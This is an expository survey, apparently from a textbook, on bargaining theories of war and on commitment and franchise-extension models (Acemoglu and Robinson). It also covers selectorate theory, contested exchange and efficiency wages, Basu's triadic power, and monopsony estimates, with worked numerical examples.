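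Powell argues that both sides can gain from an agreement even when the prize is indivisible. A war over it is a lottery that leaves both sides worse off than drawing lots with the same odds. In the original example, A and B could draw lots, with a 0.6 chance for A and 0.4 for B. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 and 0.3. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing and could still fight for an expected 0.5, so drawing lots works only if the loser can commit to accepting the result. The same argument applies to leaders who love risk, because they can gamble without fighting a war.

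This makes indivisibility a kind of commitment problem, at least when the sides care only about who gets the prize. People who regard a place as sacred may also object to drawing lots for it, and so would not value the lottery as much as an equal chance of winning a war. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, still list indivisible issues as a separate cause of war, citing religious and nationalist attachments as examples.

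### Why there may be no political Coase theorem

The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain without cost will agree on an efficient use of resources regardless of who has the legal rights. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 of damage to a laundry, and a filter would cost 40. The factory will buy the filter if the laundry has a right to clean air, and the laundry will pay for it if the factory has a right to pollute, so the filter gets installed either way. Holcombe (2018) notes that Coase's 1960 paper contains no theorem. Other economists drew it from his argument.

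In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu rejected a political version of the theorem, which would hold that a society adopts efficient policies whoever has power, because those who gain from a better policy can compensate those who lose. The factory and the laundry can rely on a court to enforce their contract, but a ruler controls the force needed to enforce a contract against him, so he cannot bind his own later use of power.

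Suppose a ruler takes 40 a year from an economy that produces 100, and protects his friends' monopolies. Ending the monopolies would raise production to 150 but also make the merchants strong enough to remove him. They could promise him a pension of 60 a year and still leave everyone else with 90 instead of 60. But once he had lost power, they would have no reason to pay. If they paid him in advance and he kept his power, he could take the money and restore the monopolies. Both sides can foresee this, so the monopolies stay. Some theorists explain the extension of the vote as a way of making such promises credible.

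The same problem inside a country can lead to war with another, as Powell shows with a model of rival factions. Suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of a disputed territory. If each country acted as a single player, both would prefer a settlement that gave this country between 0.48 and 0.68 of the territory to war. But its ruling faction gets 80 percent of whatever the country obtains if it stays in power and 20 percent if it loses power. Its chance of staying in power is 50 percent after a settlement and 90 percent after a victory, and defeat leaves both factions with nothing. War is therefore worth about 0.36 of the territory to the ruling faction, and a settlement is worth half of the country's share. The faction will fight unless the country gets at least 0.71, which is more than the 0.68 the opponent will concede.

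If the share is 0.68, the domestic opposition could make peace worthwhile for the ruling faction by promising it about 0.03 more if the faction lost power. The opposition would still expect to be much better off than after a war. But it would have to keep this promise after taking power, when it no longer had any reason to.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested in a laboratory how the ability to commit affects bargaining. Participants achieved better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when committing required them to transfer political power. But only large improvements in their ability to commit had a significant effect. Participants cooperated more than predicted when they had little ability to commit, and less than predicted when they had a lot.

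Bad policies can also survive because the many people they harm may find it too costly to organize and bargain at all, a problem Holcombe emphasizes. In that case, an enforceable promise would not be enough to produce a better policy.

### Can the theory be wrong about any war?

Lake and Wan describe the bargaining theory as the new standard way of thinking about war, but it is hard to establish how many wars each of its mechanisms explains. The historian A. J. P. Taylor judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which would make shifts in power a very important mechanism. But fear of decline can be present without being enough to cause a war, as Fearon argues about 1914.

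Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, combined randomized experiments with histories of three wars and a comparison of all the international wars in East Asia over a century. Researchers can change one factor at a time in an experiment, which they can't do with historical cases, but the historical cases involve governments facing real wars. Kenkel and Ramsay (2016), in *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, set out to estimate military strength, the costs of fighting and uncertainty from data on states. Their method assumes that governments behave as the model predicts, so it can show how large the costs would have to be if the theory were true, but showing that the theory is true requires a separate test.

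Hartzell, in *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence*, reports that a growing number of tests cast doubt on the expectation that a decisive victory in a civil war will solve the bargaining problems that caused it and so prevent another war. Hartzell also points to the limits of applying a theory of wars between states to civil wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) find existing models of the commitment problem incomplete. The two-period example assumes that a war settles everything, but most real wars leave both sides in existence. A theorist therefore also has to explain why the two sides can trust a peace agreement after fighting when they could not before.

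A more basic objection is that the theory can be fitted to any war afterward. Governments always have secrets and reasons to bluff, and no world government enforces their promises, so a historian can find both mechanisms behind every war. But both were also present during every year of peace. Fearon concedes that constant conditions cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not. He replies that theorists must first identify the mechanisms to know which variables to examine, such as the size of an expected shift in power compared with the costs of war. Powell likewise warns that "commitment problem" could become a "catch-all label" unless a few mechanisms account for many cases.

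Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) takes the objection further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war occurred is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the earlier example, A's demand of 0.9 creates a 40 percent risk of war. Whether war follows depends on B's costs, which A cannot observe and outsiders usually can't either. The theory could still be tested by comparing how often wars occur across many disputes with different levels of uncertainty.

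A commitment problem should be easier to test than private information, because an observer can see a shift in power coming, as the two sides can. Fearon's reply is therefore stronger for shifts in power. But a test has to include states that expected a large shift and stayed at peace. Histories of 1904 and 1914 can show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how often the same conditions occur without leading to war.

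## How rulers keep, share and give up power

A ruler cannot bind his own later use of power, so he may have to give some of it away before anyone will believe his promises. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson (2000) use this idea to explain why Britain's ruling class extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. They argue that the elite feared a revolution and so accepted reforms that cost the rich money in the long run. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the tax system became much more progressive.

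### What voters do with the vote

The argument needs an account of how the vote affects taxes. Haggard and Kaufman (2012) explain in *Inequality and Regime Change* that theories of this kind start from a 1981 model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, in which the median voter chooses how much to redistribute.

Suppose five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 130, so the average is 50. The government taxes everyone at the same rate t and shares the revenue equally, but a fraction t/2 of the revenue is lost because taxes discourage work. Someone with income y ends up with

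y(1 − t) + 50t(1 − t/2).

This is largest when t = 1 − y/50, or when t = 0 for anyone with above-average income. The poorest person wants a tax of 80 percent, the median voter wants 40 percent, and the two richest want none. Since preferences are single-peaked, 40 percent wins. If the richest person's income rises to 180, the average becomes 60 and the median voter wants 50 percent, so more inequality leads to more redistribution.

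If only the three richest people can vote, the median voter has an income of 60 and the tax is zero. If the other two can vote as well, the tax rises to 40 percent. The three richest would therefore need a strong reason to extend the vote.

### A threat that comes and goes

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a rich elite, who start with all the power, and a poor majority. Each period has four steps:

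1. Everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The probability that they are is q.
2. The elite decide whether to extend the vote. If they don't, they set the tax.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, but it destroys part of the economy. If there is no revolt and the poor have the vote, they set the tax.
4. People produce and receive their incomes.

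The elite can hand over only a limited amount in one period, because people can switch to household production, which the government cannot tax. If capital earns 100 in the market and 60 at home, nobody will produce for the market at a tax above 40 percent.

Suppose a revolt is worth 50 to the poor, the largest possible transfer is worth 10 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the elite make this transfer whenever they face a threat, and only then, the poor expect

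10 + 10q(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 + 90q.

Concessions are worth at least 50 only if q is at least 4/9. If q is 0.2, they are worth 28. The elite would like to promise that they will make transfers in quiet periods too, but they have no reason to pay once the threat has passed. With the vote, the poor can take 10 in every period, which is worth 100, so they don't revolt. More generally, if a revolt is worth R, each concession is worth c and the discount factor is δ, concessions are enough to prevent a revolt only if q is at least (1 − δ)(R − c)/(δc).

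The vote matters in this model only because promises cannot be enforced. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's Nobel prize in economics, illustrates this with a one-period version. If the two classes could sign a binding agreement on taxes and transfers, the elite would never extend the vote.

In the model, the elite are less likely to extend the vote when revolt threatens often. If q is 0.8, the poor can expect regular concessions, so the elite can prevent revolt by conceding about 6 in each period when it threatens. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the 1880s without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

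Neither country fits the model neatly. German men over 25 could already vote after 1870, but their parliament could not appoint ministers. In Britain, the prime minister Earl Grey said of the 1832 reform, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", but it left about 23 million people without the vote and an electorate of only 813,000. In the basic model, extending the vote has no value as a commitment if the poor remain a minority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to allow for gradual reform.

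The model's prediction for low values of q also needs qualifying, because the elite are certain to extend the vote at the first threat only if q is below 2/27, or about 7 percent. Suppose q is 0.2 and the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat. They would accept a concession of 10 now, since that and the vote later would be worth about 74 to them. The elite would then gain by delaying, but if they always delayed, the poor would revolt. In equilibrium, the elite extend the vote with a probability of about one quarter at each threat, and the poor sometimes revolt when they don't get it. Acemoglu and Robinson have published a correction to their original proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds to it by treating democratization as a matter of degree.

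These calculations assume that strategies do not depend on past play. If they can depend on it, the elite may keep paying in quiet periods for fear that the poor will punish a broken promise at the next opportunity. Concessions then work at somewhat lower values of q, but still not when threats are very rare.

### Repression and coups

In their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson also let the elite respond to threats with repression. Suppose repression always works and costs the elite k each time, and transfers cost the elite exactly what the poor receive. If q is 0.2, repressing every threat costs a total of 2.8 times k, while extending the vote costs 100. The elite therefore prefer repression if k is below about 36.

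Inequality gives the poor more to gain from a revolt, but it also gives the rich more to lose from democracy and so more reason to repress. Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that democratization is most likely when inequality is moderate. The political scientist Carles Boix, using a similar model, expected it to be most likely when inequality is low.

The elite may also take power back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001), democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to stage a coup, especially in a recession, when they have less to lose from the disruption. The majority would like to prevent this by promising lower taxes, but it cannot commit to keeping them low once the danger passes. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

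### What the explanation assumes

Four assumptions are critical:

- **Each class acts as one.** Acemoglu and Robinson rule out free riding by assuming that people who stay home get no share of the seized wealth. They leave aside the problem of coordination, which can keep a crowd at home even when everyone would gain by acting together.
- **Revolution is feasible.** If a revolt succeeded only half the time and failure brought the poor nothing, it would be worth 25 instead of 50. Concessions would then be enough whenever q was at least 1/6.
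- **Democracy binds.** If a coup would end all transfers, the vote is worth 50 to the poor only if democracy has at least an 8/9 chance of surviving from each period to the next.
- **Democracy redistributes.** If the rich kept enough influence to hold transfers to 4 per period, the vote would be worth only 40, and the poor would revolt anyway.

Acemoglu and Robinson themselves studied how the last assumption can fail. In their 2008 model of "captured democracy", an elite that loses formal power invests more in informal power. Their example is the American South after the Civil War, where landowners replaced slavery with violence, limits on workers' mobility and exclusion from the vote.

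Income inequality in England and Wales did fall after the reforms. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. But in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that inequality does not uniformly fall after countries democratize. Inequality tends to rise where land is unequally distributed or where the middle class is not much richer than the poor. The basic model instead predicts that inequality will fall in a very unequal country, because the poor majority should vote for high taxes.

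### Reform without fear of the poor

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that part of the elite may want a larger electorate even if the poor pose no threat. Suppose a politician can spend 1,000 on a sewer worth 5 to every citizen, or divide the money among the voters he needs to win. If he needs 50 voters, he can give each of them 20, so he buys their votes. If he needs 500, he can give each only 2, so he wins more support by building the sewer. Members of the elite who want sewers more than favors would therefore gain from extending the vote.

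In *Inequality and Democratisation* and a later book (2014), Ansell and Samuels argue that newly rich groups without political power want democracy as protection because they fear the state will take their property. In their model, a landed elite taxes everyone else for its own benefit, and a rising bourgeoisie decides whether to rebel.

Suppose the bourgeoisie earns 100, and the elite takes 30 percent of it. Under a parliament the bourgeoisie would pay 10 percent, so winning a rebellion would save it 20. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects to save 6, less than the 8 a rebellion would cost. Now suppose industry grows until the bourgeoisie earns 200 and has an even chance of winning. It now expects to save 20, so rebellion becomes a credible threat.

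Growth of this kind raises income inequality, so Ansell and Samuels expect income inequality to make democratization more likely. They contrast China in 1880, where almost everyone was poor and the Gini coefficient was only 0.24, with Britain in 1867, where it was 0.51. They expect unequal landholding to make democratization less likely, because it strengthens the landed elite. In their statistical tests, both kinds of inequality have the predicted effects.

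Elites may also extend secure property rights to get other people to invest more. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models this motive and contrasts it with explanations based on the threat of revolution. An elite from a minority identity group has less incentive to extend these rights.

### Does unrest lead to democracy?

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) used 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 to test whether governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events in nearby countries. A revolution abroad can frighten a government, but it is less likely than unrest at home to be a reaction to that government's own plans for reform. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that the effect was large and statistically significant. It also cites evidence that democratization became more likely after droughts and economic contractions, which fits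 the idea that such shocks give people a temporary opportunity to revolt.

Several theories predict that unrest leads to reform, but Acemoglu and Robinson also make the more distinctive prediction that *frequent* unrest makes a transfer of power less likely. Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger (2018) tested this with Russia's Great Reforms, which created elected local assemblies in 1864. They compared peasants' representation in each district with how often peasant unrest had occurred there in the years before the reform. Because the records contain errors and other factors could have affected both unrest and representation, they used differences in unrest that they could trace to the history of serfdom and to religious divisions.

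Peasants received less representation where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts. The model's explanation is that representation serves as a commitment to future transfers, but the pattern of redistribution after the reform did not fit this.

Haggard and Kaufman examined the histories of transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 to see whether distributive conflict drove them. They counted a transition as a case of distributive conflict if poorer groups mobilized over economic grievances and the rising cost of repression seemed to make the elite compromise or leave. They deliberately kept the criteria generous to the theory by not requiring redistribution to be the protesters' only aim. Even so, only 55 percent of the transitions in one dataset and 58 percent in another qualified. Under stricter definitions of democracy, the share in the second dataset fell to 48 and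 then 42 percent.

Inequality made little visible difference to where the transitions took place. About 30 percent were in the most unequal third of developing countries, where Boix expected few, as did Acemoglu and Robinson. Most of these involved distributive conflict, so the elites there had faced the pressure that, in these theories, leads elites to repress.

The Academy regards these results as favorable, since no other theory in the study did better. That seems generous, because Haggard and Kaufman did not require evidence that the elite used democracy to make a promise credible. The claim that elites do so distinguishes Acemoglu and Robinson's theory from the older view that rulers give way under pressure.

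### Democracy by mistake

*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) did look for evidence of commitment. Treisman used more than 2,000 sources to compile histories of 270 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015, then judged how well each episode fitted five theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately. The table shows the share of episodes that "probably" or "very probably" fitted, averaged over eight definitions of democratization.

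| Reason for choosing democracy | Share of episodes (%) |
|---|---|
| To commit to redistribution and so prevent revolution | 5 |
| To win votes for the ruling party | 5 |
| To motivate citizens to fight in a war | 5 |
| To reduce patronage, as Lizzeri and Persico argued | 2 |
| To end a long deadlock between rival groups | 16 |
| At least one of these | 29 |

South Africa in 1994 fits the commitment theory best, because the white elite had reason to fear revolution and the settlement explicitly included redistribution. Popular mobilization preceded at least three quarters of all episodes, but it was often about something else, such as a lost war or a stolen election. In many cases, protesters overthrew the government and its successors introduced democracy.

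Treisman found that rulers' mistakes probably contributed to 74 percent of the episodes he studied. In 1848 France's king, Louis-Philippe, refused to add even 50,000 voters to the electorate and lost his throne. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite he was sure he would win, but lost. A research assistant independently coded 14 of the episodes and, like Treisman, found mistakes in 12 of them.

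The Academy objects that Treisman's idea of a mistake is very broad. He counts a choice as a mistake if an available alternative was better given the true probabilities, even if the ruler reasoned well from what he knew. A ruler in a game with private information could therefore make such a mistake by underestimating his opponents, just as the state in the previous section demands too much because it doesn't know its opponent's costs of war. Treisman's result is evidence against models in which everyone can see how serious the threat is, but it doesn't rule out other game-theoretic explanations.

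The Academy also notes that a new elite had replaced the old one before democratization in up to 49 percent of episodes, and that Treisman's method does not reveal why the new elite chose democracy. Treisman may therefore have missed some cases of commitment, though hardly enough to make it the usual path. He acknowledges that he studied only successful democratizations, so his figures cannot show how often autocrats make similar mistakes and stay in power.

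The 2024 prize has not settled the dispute. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on the laureates' work, emphasizes how institutions shape bargaining between political actors and cites Haggard and Kaufman's 2016 book in support. That book also argues that inequality has played only a limited role in transitions, so it supports the laureates' general approach better than their original model.

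### Buying a winning coalition

Most of these theories treat the elite as a group with common interests. Selectorate theory models how a single ruler keeps the support of the people around him. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues describe political systems by two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A military junta has a small selectorate and a small coalition. A one-party state with rigged elections may have millions in its selectorate, but its leader still needs only a small coalition, while a democratic leader needs a large one.

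A ruler can give his coalition private rewards, such as contracts, or provide public goods, such as sewers, that benefit everybody. As in Lizzeri and Persico's argument, private rewards become expensive when many people must receive them. A ruler who needs 50 supporters will therefore tend to hand out contracts, but he has more reason to provide public goods if he needs 500.

Private rewards also create loyalty. A challenger can offer the ruler's supporters a great deal to defect, but cannot commit to keeping them once he is in power. Suppose each current supporter has a W/S chance of a place in the challenger's permanent coalition. The ruler has revenue R each period and uses only private rewards, and the challenger would spend all of R on his coalition in his first period. To keep his supporters, the ruler must pay each of them an amount g such that

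g/(1 − δ) = R/W + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (W/S) × g.

The left side is the value of staying loyal forever. The right side is the challenger's first payment plus the chance of similar rewards later. Solving for the coalition's total pay gives Wg = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S). With revenue of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Paid to each supporter | Kept by the ruler |
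|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 3.6 | 818 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 900 |

A larger selectorate makes supporters easier to replace, so they accept less. This is one explanation for why a dictator might give millions of people a meaningless vote. Public goods don't make supporters loyal, because supporters will enjoy the next ruler's public goods whether or not they belong to his coalition. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large coalitions will provide more public goods and find it harder to stay in office.

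Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested these predictions with data from many countries in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and concluded that coalition size explains most of the effects usually credited to democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a flaw in the statistics. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors had controlled for democracy using only the part of their democracy measure that coalition size could not predict. That part is uncorrelated with coalition size, so including it leaves the estimated effect of coalition size the same as if democracy had been left out.

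Suppose a larger coalition by itself raises school enrollment by 2 percentage points, and the other features of democracy that usually come with it add 3. The procedure would credit all 5 points to the coalition.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted this criticism in their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They ran new tests that controlled directly for other elements of democracy, and maintained that W still predicts how much leaders provide in public goods and private benefits. Measurement remains a problem, because nobody can count a dictator's essential supporters directly. Researchers instead infer W from features of a country's institutions, such as how it chooses its executive. Standard measures of democracy rely on much the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy.

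## Power in labour markets and other exchanges

A dictator's supporters stay loyal partly because they could lose their rewards if he fell. Economists disagree about whether employers have similar power over workers. Some argue that no one has power over anyone else in a competitive market, because anyone who dislikes a deal can make an equally good one elsewhere.

### Dismissing a grocer

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave this view its strongest form in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They argued that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a customer has over a grocer. Just as a customer can ask for tuna instead of bread and shop elsewhere if the grocer refuses, an employer can ask for a letter to be typed before the filing and dismiss an employee who refuses. The employee, in turn, can quit.

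In its pure form, the view that such exchanges contain no power has three premises:

- Contracts cover everything that matters to either side, including how hard the employee works.
- Enforcing a contract costs nothing.
- Each side can replace the other without loss.

If these premises hold, nobody has power over anyone else, even when inequality is great. Ertürk (2016), in *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure*, explains that under perfect competition a person's next best alternative is almost as good as their current position, whatever their wealth, status or political influence. For example, a cleaner who loses her job can immediately start another that is almost as good.

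Alchian and Demsetz relied mainly on the third premise. *A Tale of Two Cities* argues that their case weakens unless employer and employee can replace each other at almost no cost. Alchian and Demsetz did not assume that work is easy to observe. When two people lift cargo onto a truck together, it is hard to tell who is slacking, and they explained the firm as a way to pay somebody to watch. But dismissal is no penalty for a slacker who can easily get an equally good job.

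### A job worth keeping

In *The Revenge of Homo Economicus* (1993), Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis drop the first two premises. They use the term "contested exchange" for a deal in which one side is supposed to provide something burdensome and no outside party will make it do so. What each side gets then depends partly on its own ability to enforce its claims. Employment is their main example, since a contract can specify hours but not how carefully someone works.

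Suppose working hard costs an employee 10 a year in effort. An employee who shirks has a 0.25 chance of being caught and dismissed. Let V be the amount by which keeping the job, including its future benefits, is better for the employee than losing it. Shirking saves 10 and has an expected cost of 0.25V, so the employee works hard only if

0.25V ≥ 10, which means V ≥ 40.

In general, V, the amount by which the job is worth more than the worker's next best position, must be at least the cost of effort divided by the chance of getting caught shirking. With an effort cost of 10, if that chance fell to 0.1, V would have to be at least 100.

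An employer therefore has a reason to pay more than it would take to fill the job. Dropping the other two premises thus makes the third fail as well. Dismissal costs the employee at least 40 but costs the employer little, because other people want the job. Some of them would accept less pay, but the employer turns them down because it expects them to shirk at the lower wage. Bowles and Gintis regard this as power because the employer can get more effort from an employee by threatening dismissal, and the employee's threat to quit is weaker.

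In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz worked out what happens when all employers do this. If every firm raises its pay, a dismissed worker can get the same high pay elsewhere, so high pay deters shirking only if new jobs are hard to find. Suppose workers have a yearly discount factor of 0.9, keep their jobs unless they are caught shirking, and spend at least a year out of work after a dismissal. The extra pay in the table is the amount above the wage at which workers would be just as well off out of work.

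| Yearly chance of finding an equally good job | Extra pay per year needed to deter shirking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 24.4 |

If workers could start an equally good job as soon as they were dismissed, no amount of extra pay would make them afraid of dismissal. Higher pay also leads firms to hire fewer people, which makes jobs harder to find. In equilibrium, unemployment is high enough to make workers afraid of dismissal.

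A critical assumption is that workers cannot pay for their jobs. If a new employee could leave a deposit of 40 and forfeit it if caught shirking, the threat of losing it would deter shirking without extra pay. But many workers could not afford the deposit, and the employer would be tempted to make false accusations to keep it.

The employee gains from the extra pay, even though it gives the employer power over them. The losers are people who want a job at the going wage but can't find one.

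Employers can break their promises too. Ertürk gives the example of an undocumented migrant laborer whose employer cheats her of a day's wages and who can't realistically go to court. Suppose an honest deal is worth 10 to each side. By withholding some of the pay, the employer gets 12 and leaves the laborer with 4. If her next best option is worth only 2, she stays, and the employer can keep cheating her. Their quarrels reduce the total gain from 20 to 16, so unequal power can shrink the gains from trade as well as divide them unequally.

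### Threats that work through a third party

Some employers can make a worker worse off than if the two had never met. *One Kind of Power* (Basu, 1986) describes a landlord who hires a laborer, and a merchant who sells goods to both.

Suppose each hour of work is worth 20 to the landlord. The effort of working h hours lowers the laborer's payoff by h²/2, so each hour is harder than the last. Being able to buy from the merchant is worth 40 to the laborer. The table shows three ways the landlord could hire him. The landlord's and laborer's gains are measured relative to the case where the laborer does not work for the landlord but both still trade with the merchant.

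| Landlord's method | Hours | Total pay | Laborer's gain | Landlord's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets an hourly wage and lets the laborer choose his hours | 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Makes such an offer and threatens to cut the laborer off from the merchant | 20 | 160 | −40 | 240 |

The third method is harsher than the second, which economists had usually treated as the harshest available. The landlord announces that if the laborer refuses his offer, he will stop buying from any merchant who still sells to the laborer. The merchant would comply because the landlord is the bigger customer. The laborer would then lose 40 by refusing, so he accepts a deal that leaves him 40 worse off than if he had never met the landlord.

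The combined gain is 200 with or without the threat, so an economist looking only for inefficiency would miss the threat. Basu asks whether the exchange is voluntary. He compares it to a mugging in which the victim chooses to hand over his watch rather than die. Like the victim, the laborer cannot return to his original position by refusing, whereas a customer can leave a shop no worse off than when they entered.

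Basu accepts that the landlord only threatens not to trade, which he is free to do. Basu still has good reason to compare the laborer's position with what it would have been without the landlord. If choosing the better of two remaining options were enough to make a choice free, the laborer's choice would be free, but so would that of the mugging victim.

The model's weakness is that the landlord's threat is not credible. If the laborer refused and the merchant kept selling to him, the landlord would have to give up goods he wants in order to punish the merchant, and would gain nothing. Like the president's threat to veto deep cuts, the threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium but not of a subgame-perfect one. Basu acknowledges the problem but keeps Nash equilibrium because people do make such threats in reality. He suggests that a landlord could have a reputation for vindictiveness.

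In later work, Hatlebakk (2002), *A new and robust subgame perfect equilibrium*, shows that the threat can be credible if the landlord, laborer and merchant deal with one another indefinitely. The laborer then does as badly as in Basu's model, and the merchant gets a share of the landlord's extra profit. Hatlebakk (2011), *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal*, finds that with one landlord and several merchants, the threat is credible even in a single encounter, because a landlord who can buy from somebody else loses little by boycotting one merchant.

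Hatlebakk also tested the model with household data from Nepal. Wages there depended on the number of landlords, the distance to merchants and the distance to outside markets. Ordinary competition for workers could explain why the number of landlords matters. The merchants' influence on wages also depended on the number of landlords, which is a more distinctive prediction of the three-party model.

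In another of Basu's models, a go-between has power only because people believe he does. Suppose the first of three officials needs a license from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first, so no two of them can swap. Each values the license he needs at 5 and feels guilt worth 2 for every license he gives out improperly. A "man of influence" asks each official to give one license to the official who needs it and another to the go-between himself. If the officials believe he can get them the licenses they need, they agree, because each still gains 5 − 4 = 1. The go-between gets three licenses although he had nothing to trade.

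Governments can also use third parties to put pressure on one another. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2023) models a government that combines threats from separate economic relationships, often including threats from third parties that are themselves under pressure. A country that might resist one threat can find it too costly to resist them all at once.

### How easily workers leave

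Economists test the third premise by measuring how many workers a firm loses when it cuts pay. The firm's labor supply elasticity, η, is the percentage change in its workforce when its wage changes by 1 percent. If workers could switch jobs without loss, even a tiny pay cut would drive all of them away, and η would be infinite. If η is finite, economists say the firm has monopsony power. Monopsony originally meant a market with a single buyer, but a firm with many competitors can also have monopsony power, because its workers may not know about other jobs or may prefer their current one for its location or hours.

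A firm that raises its wage to attract one more worker must usually pay its existing workers more too. The real cost of the extra worker is therefore w(1 + 1/η), where w is the wage. A firm that chooses its wage to maximize profit keeps hiring until this cost equals the value of what the last worker adds, so

w = η/(1 + η) × the value of what the last worker adds.

| η | Wage as a share of what the last worker adds |
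|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 91% |

*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu 2026) reviews estimates of η from many countries and industries. Most are between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2, so a typical firm that cut its wage by 10 percent would lose about a fifth of its workers. These estimates are strong evidence against the third premise.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, found a labor supply elasticity of only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, even though a market with many employers and easy switching might be expected to come closer to perfect competition. They drew on five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random, and on how quickly workers took up hundreds of thousands of batches of tasks, after allowing for differences in the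 tasks' descriptions and other features.

In one experiment that Dube and colleagues describe in a 2018 version of the paper, researchers invited 1,800 workers to judge whether a product review was positive or negative. Each pay rate went to 600 of them:

| Pay | Workers who accepted |
|---|---|
| 3 cents | 357 (59.5%) |
| 4 cents | 351 (58.5%) |
| 5 cents | 371 (61.8%) |

Raising pay by two thirds made almost no difference. This experiment alone could not rule out an elasticity of zero, but the other evidence also gave very low estimates. Dube and colleagues calculate that employers on the site who fully used their power would pay workers less than 20 percent of the value of their output. They suggest that workers have different tastes in tasks and find tasks hard to compare, since the site did not let people sort them by hourly pay.

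### From elasticities to wages

A low elasticity means a firm could cut pay without losing many workers, but it may not have done so. Caldwell and colleagues give the example of a firm that has monopsony power but cannot use it because a minimum wage forces it to pay workers the full value of what they add.

A firm's need to motivate workers can also make wages a poor measure of its power. Suppose each worker produces output worth 30 an hour and η is 2, so the formula gives a wage of 20. If employees would shirk at any wage below 24, the firm pays 24. An analyst who knew only the wage and the output would conclude that η was 4. Caldwell and colleagues show that this need can either weaken or strengthen the effect of monopsony power on wages, and they warn against using wages to infer elasticities, or the reverse.

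A test from Germany casts doubt on the standard model, in which firms hold wages down because workers are slow to leave. In this model, a minimum wage that forces firms to pay more should narrow the gap between pay and productivity. In *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026) studied the high minimum wage that Germany introduced in 2015 and found that the gap changed by only 0 to 25 percent as much as the model predicted. They suggest that the gap may mostly have other causes, the measurements may be wrong, the minimum wage may have caused widespread labor shortages, or the model may be incomplete. The result is therefore harder to reconcile with the model's wage formula than with the finding that workers are slow to leave.

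Economists also disagree about what a gap between pay and productivity means. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, explains why it does not necessarily indicate inefficiency. Nor does it have to involve a threat. A nurse may accept lower pay at a nearby hospital because she values the short commute. Although some would hesitate to call that power, the hospital can pay her less because she would be worse off if she left, and dismissal would hurt her for the same reason. Alchian and Demsetz assumed that workers lose nothing by leaving.

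Employers on Mechanical Turk could hold down pay but had little ability to punish a worker directly, because a worker who lost a 4-cent task lost at most 4 cents. But they could also reject finished work, and other employers could exclude workers whose work had been rejected too often. An employer could therefore damage a worker's chances with other employers, much as Basu's landlord could cut the laborer off from the merchant.

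## Repeated games and institutions with many equilibria

Hatlebakk showed that a landlord's threat to boycott a merchant can be empty in a single encounter but credible among people who deal with one another indefinitely. Repetition lets people reward or punish each other later for what they do now. Repetition also creates many more equilibria, which makes it harder to explain why people ended up in one rather than another.

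### Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

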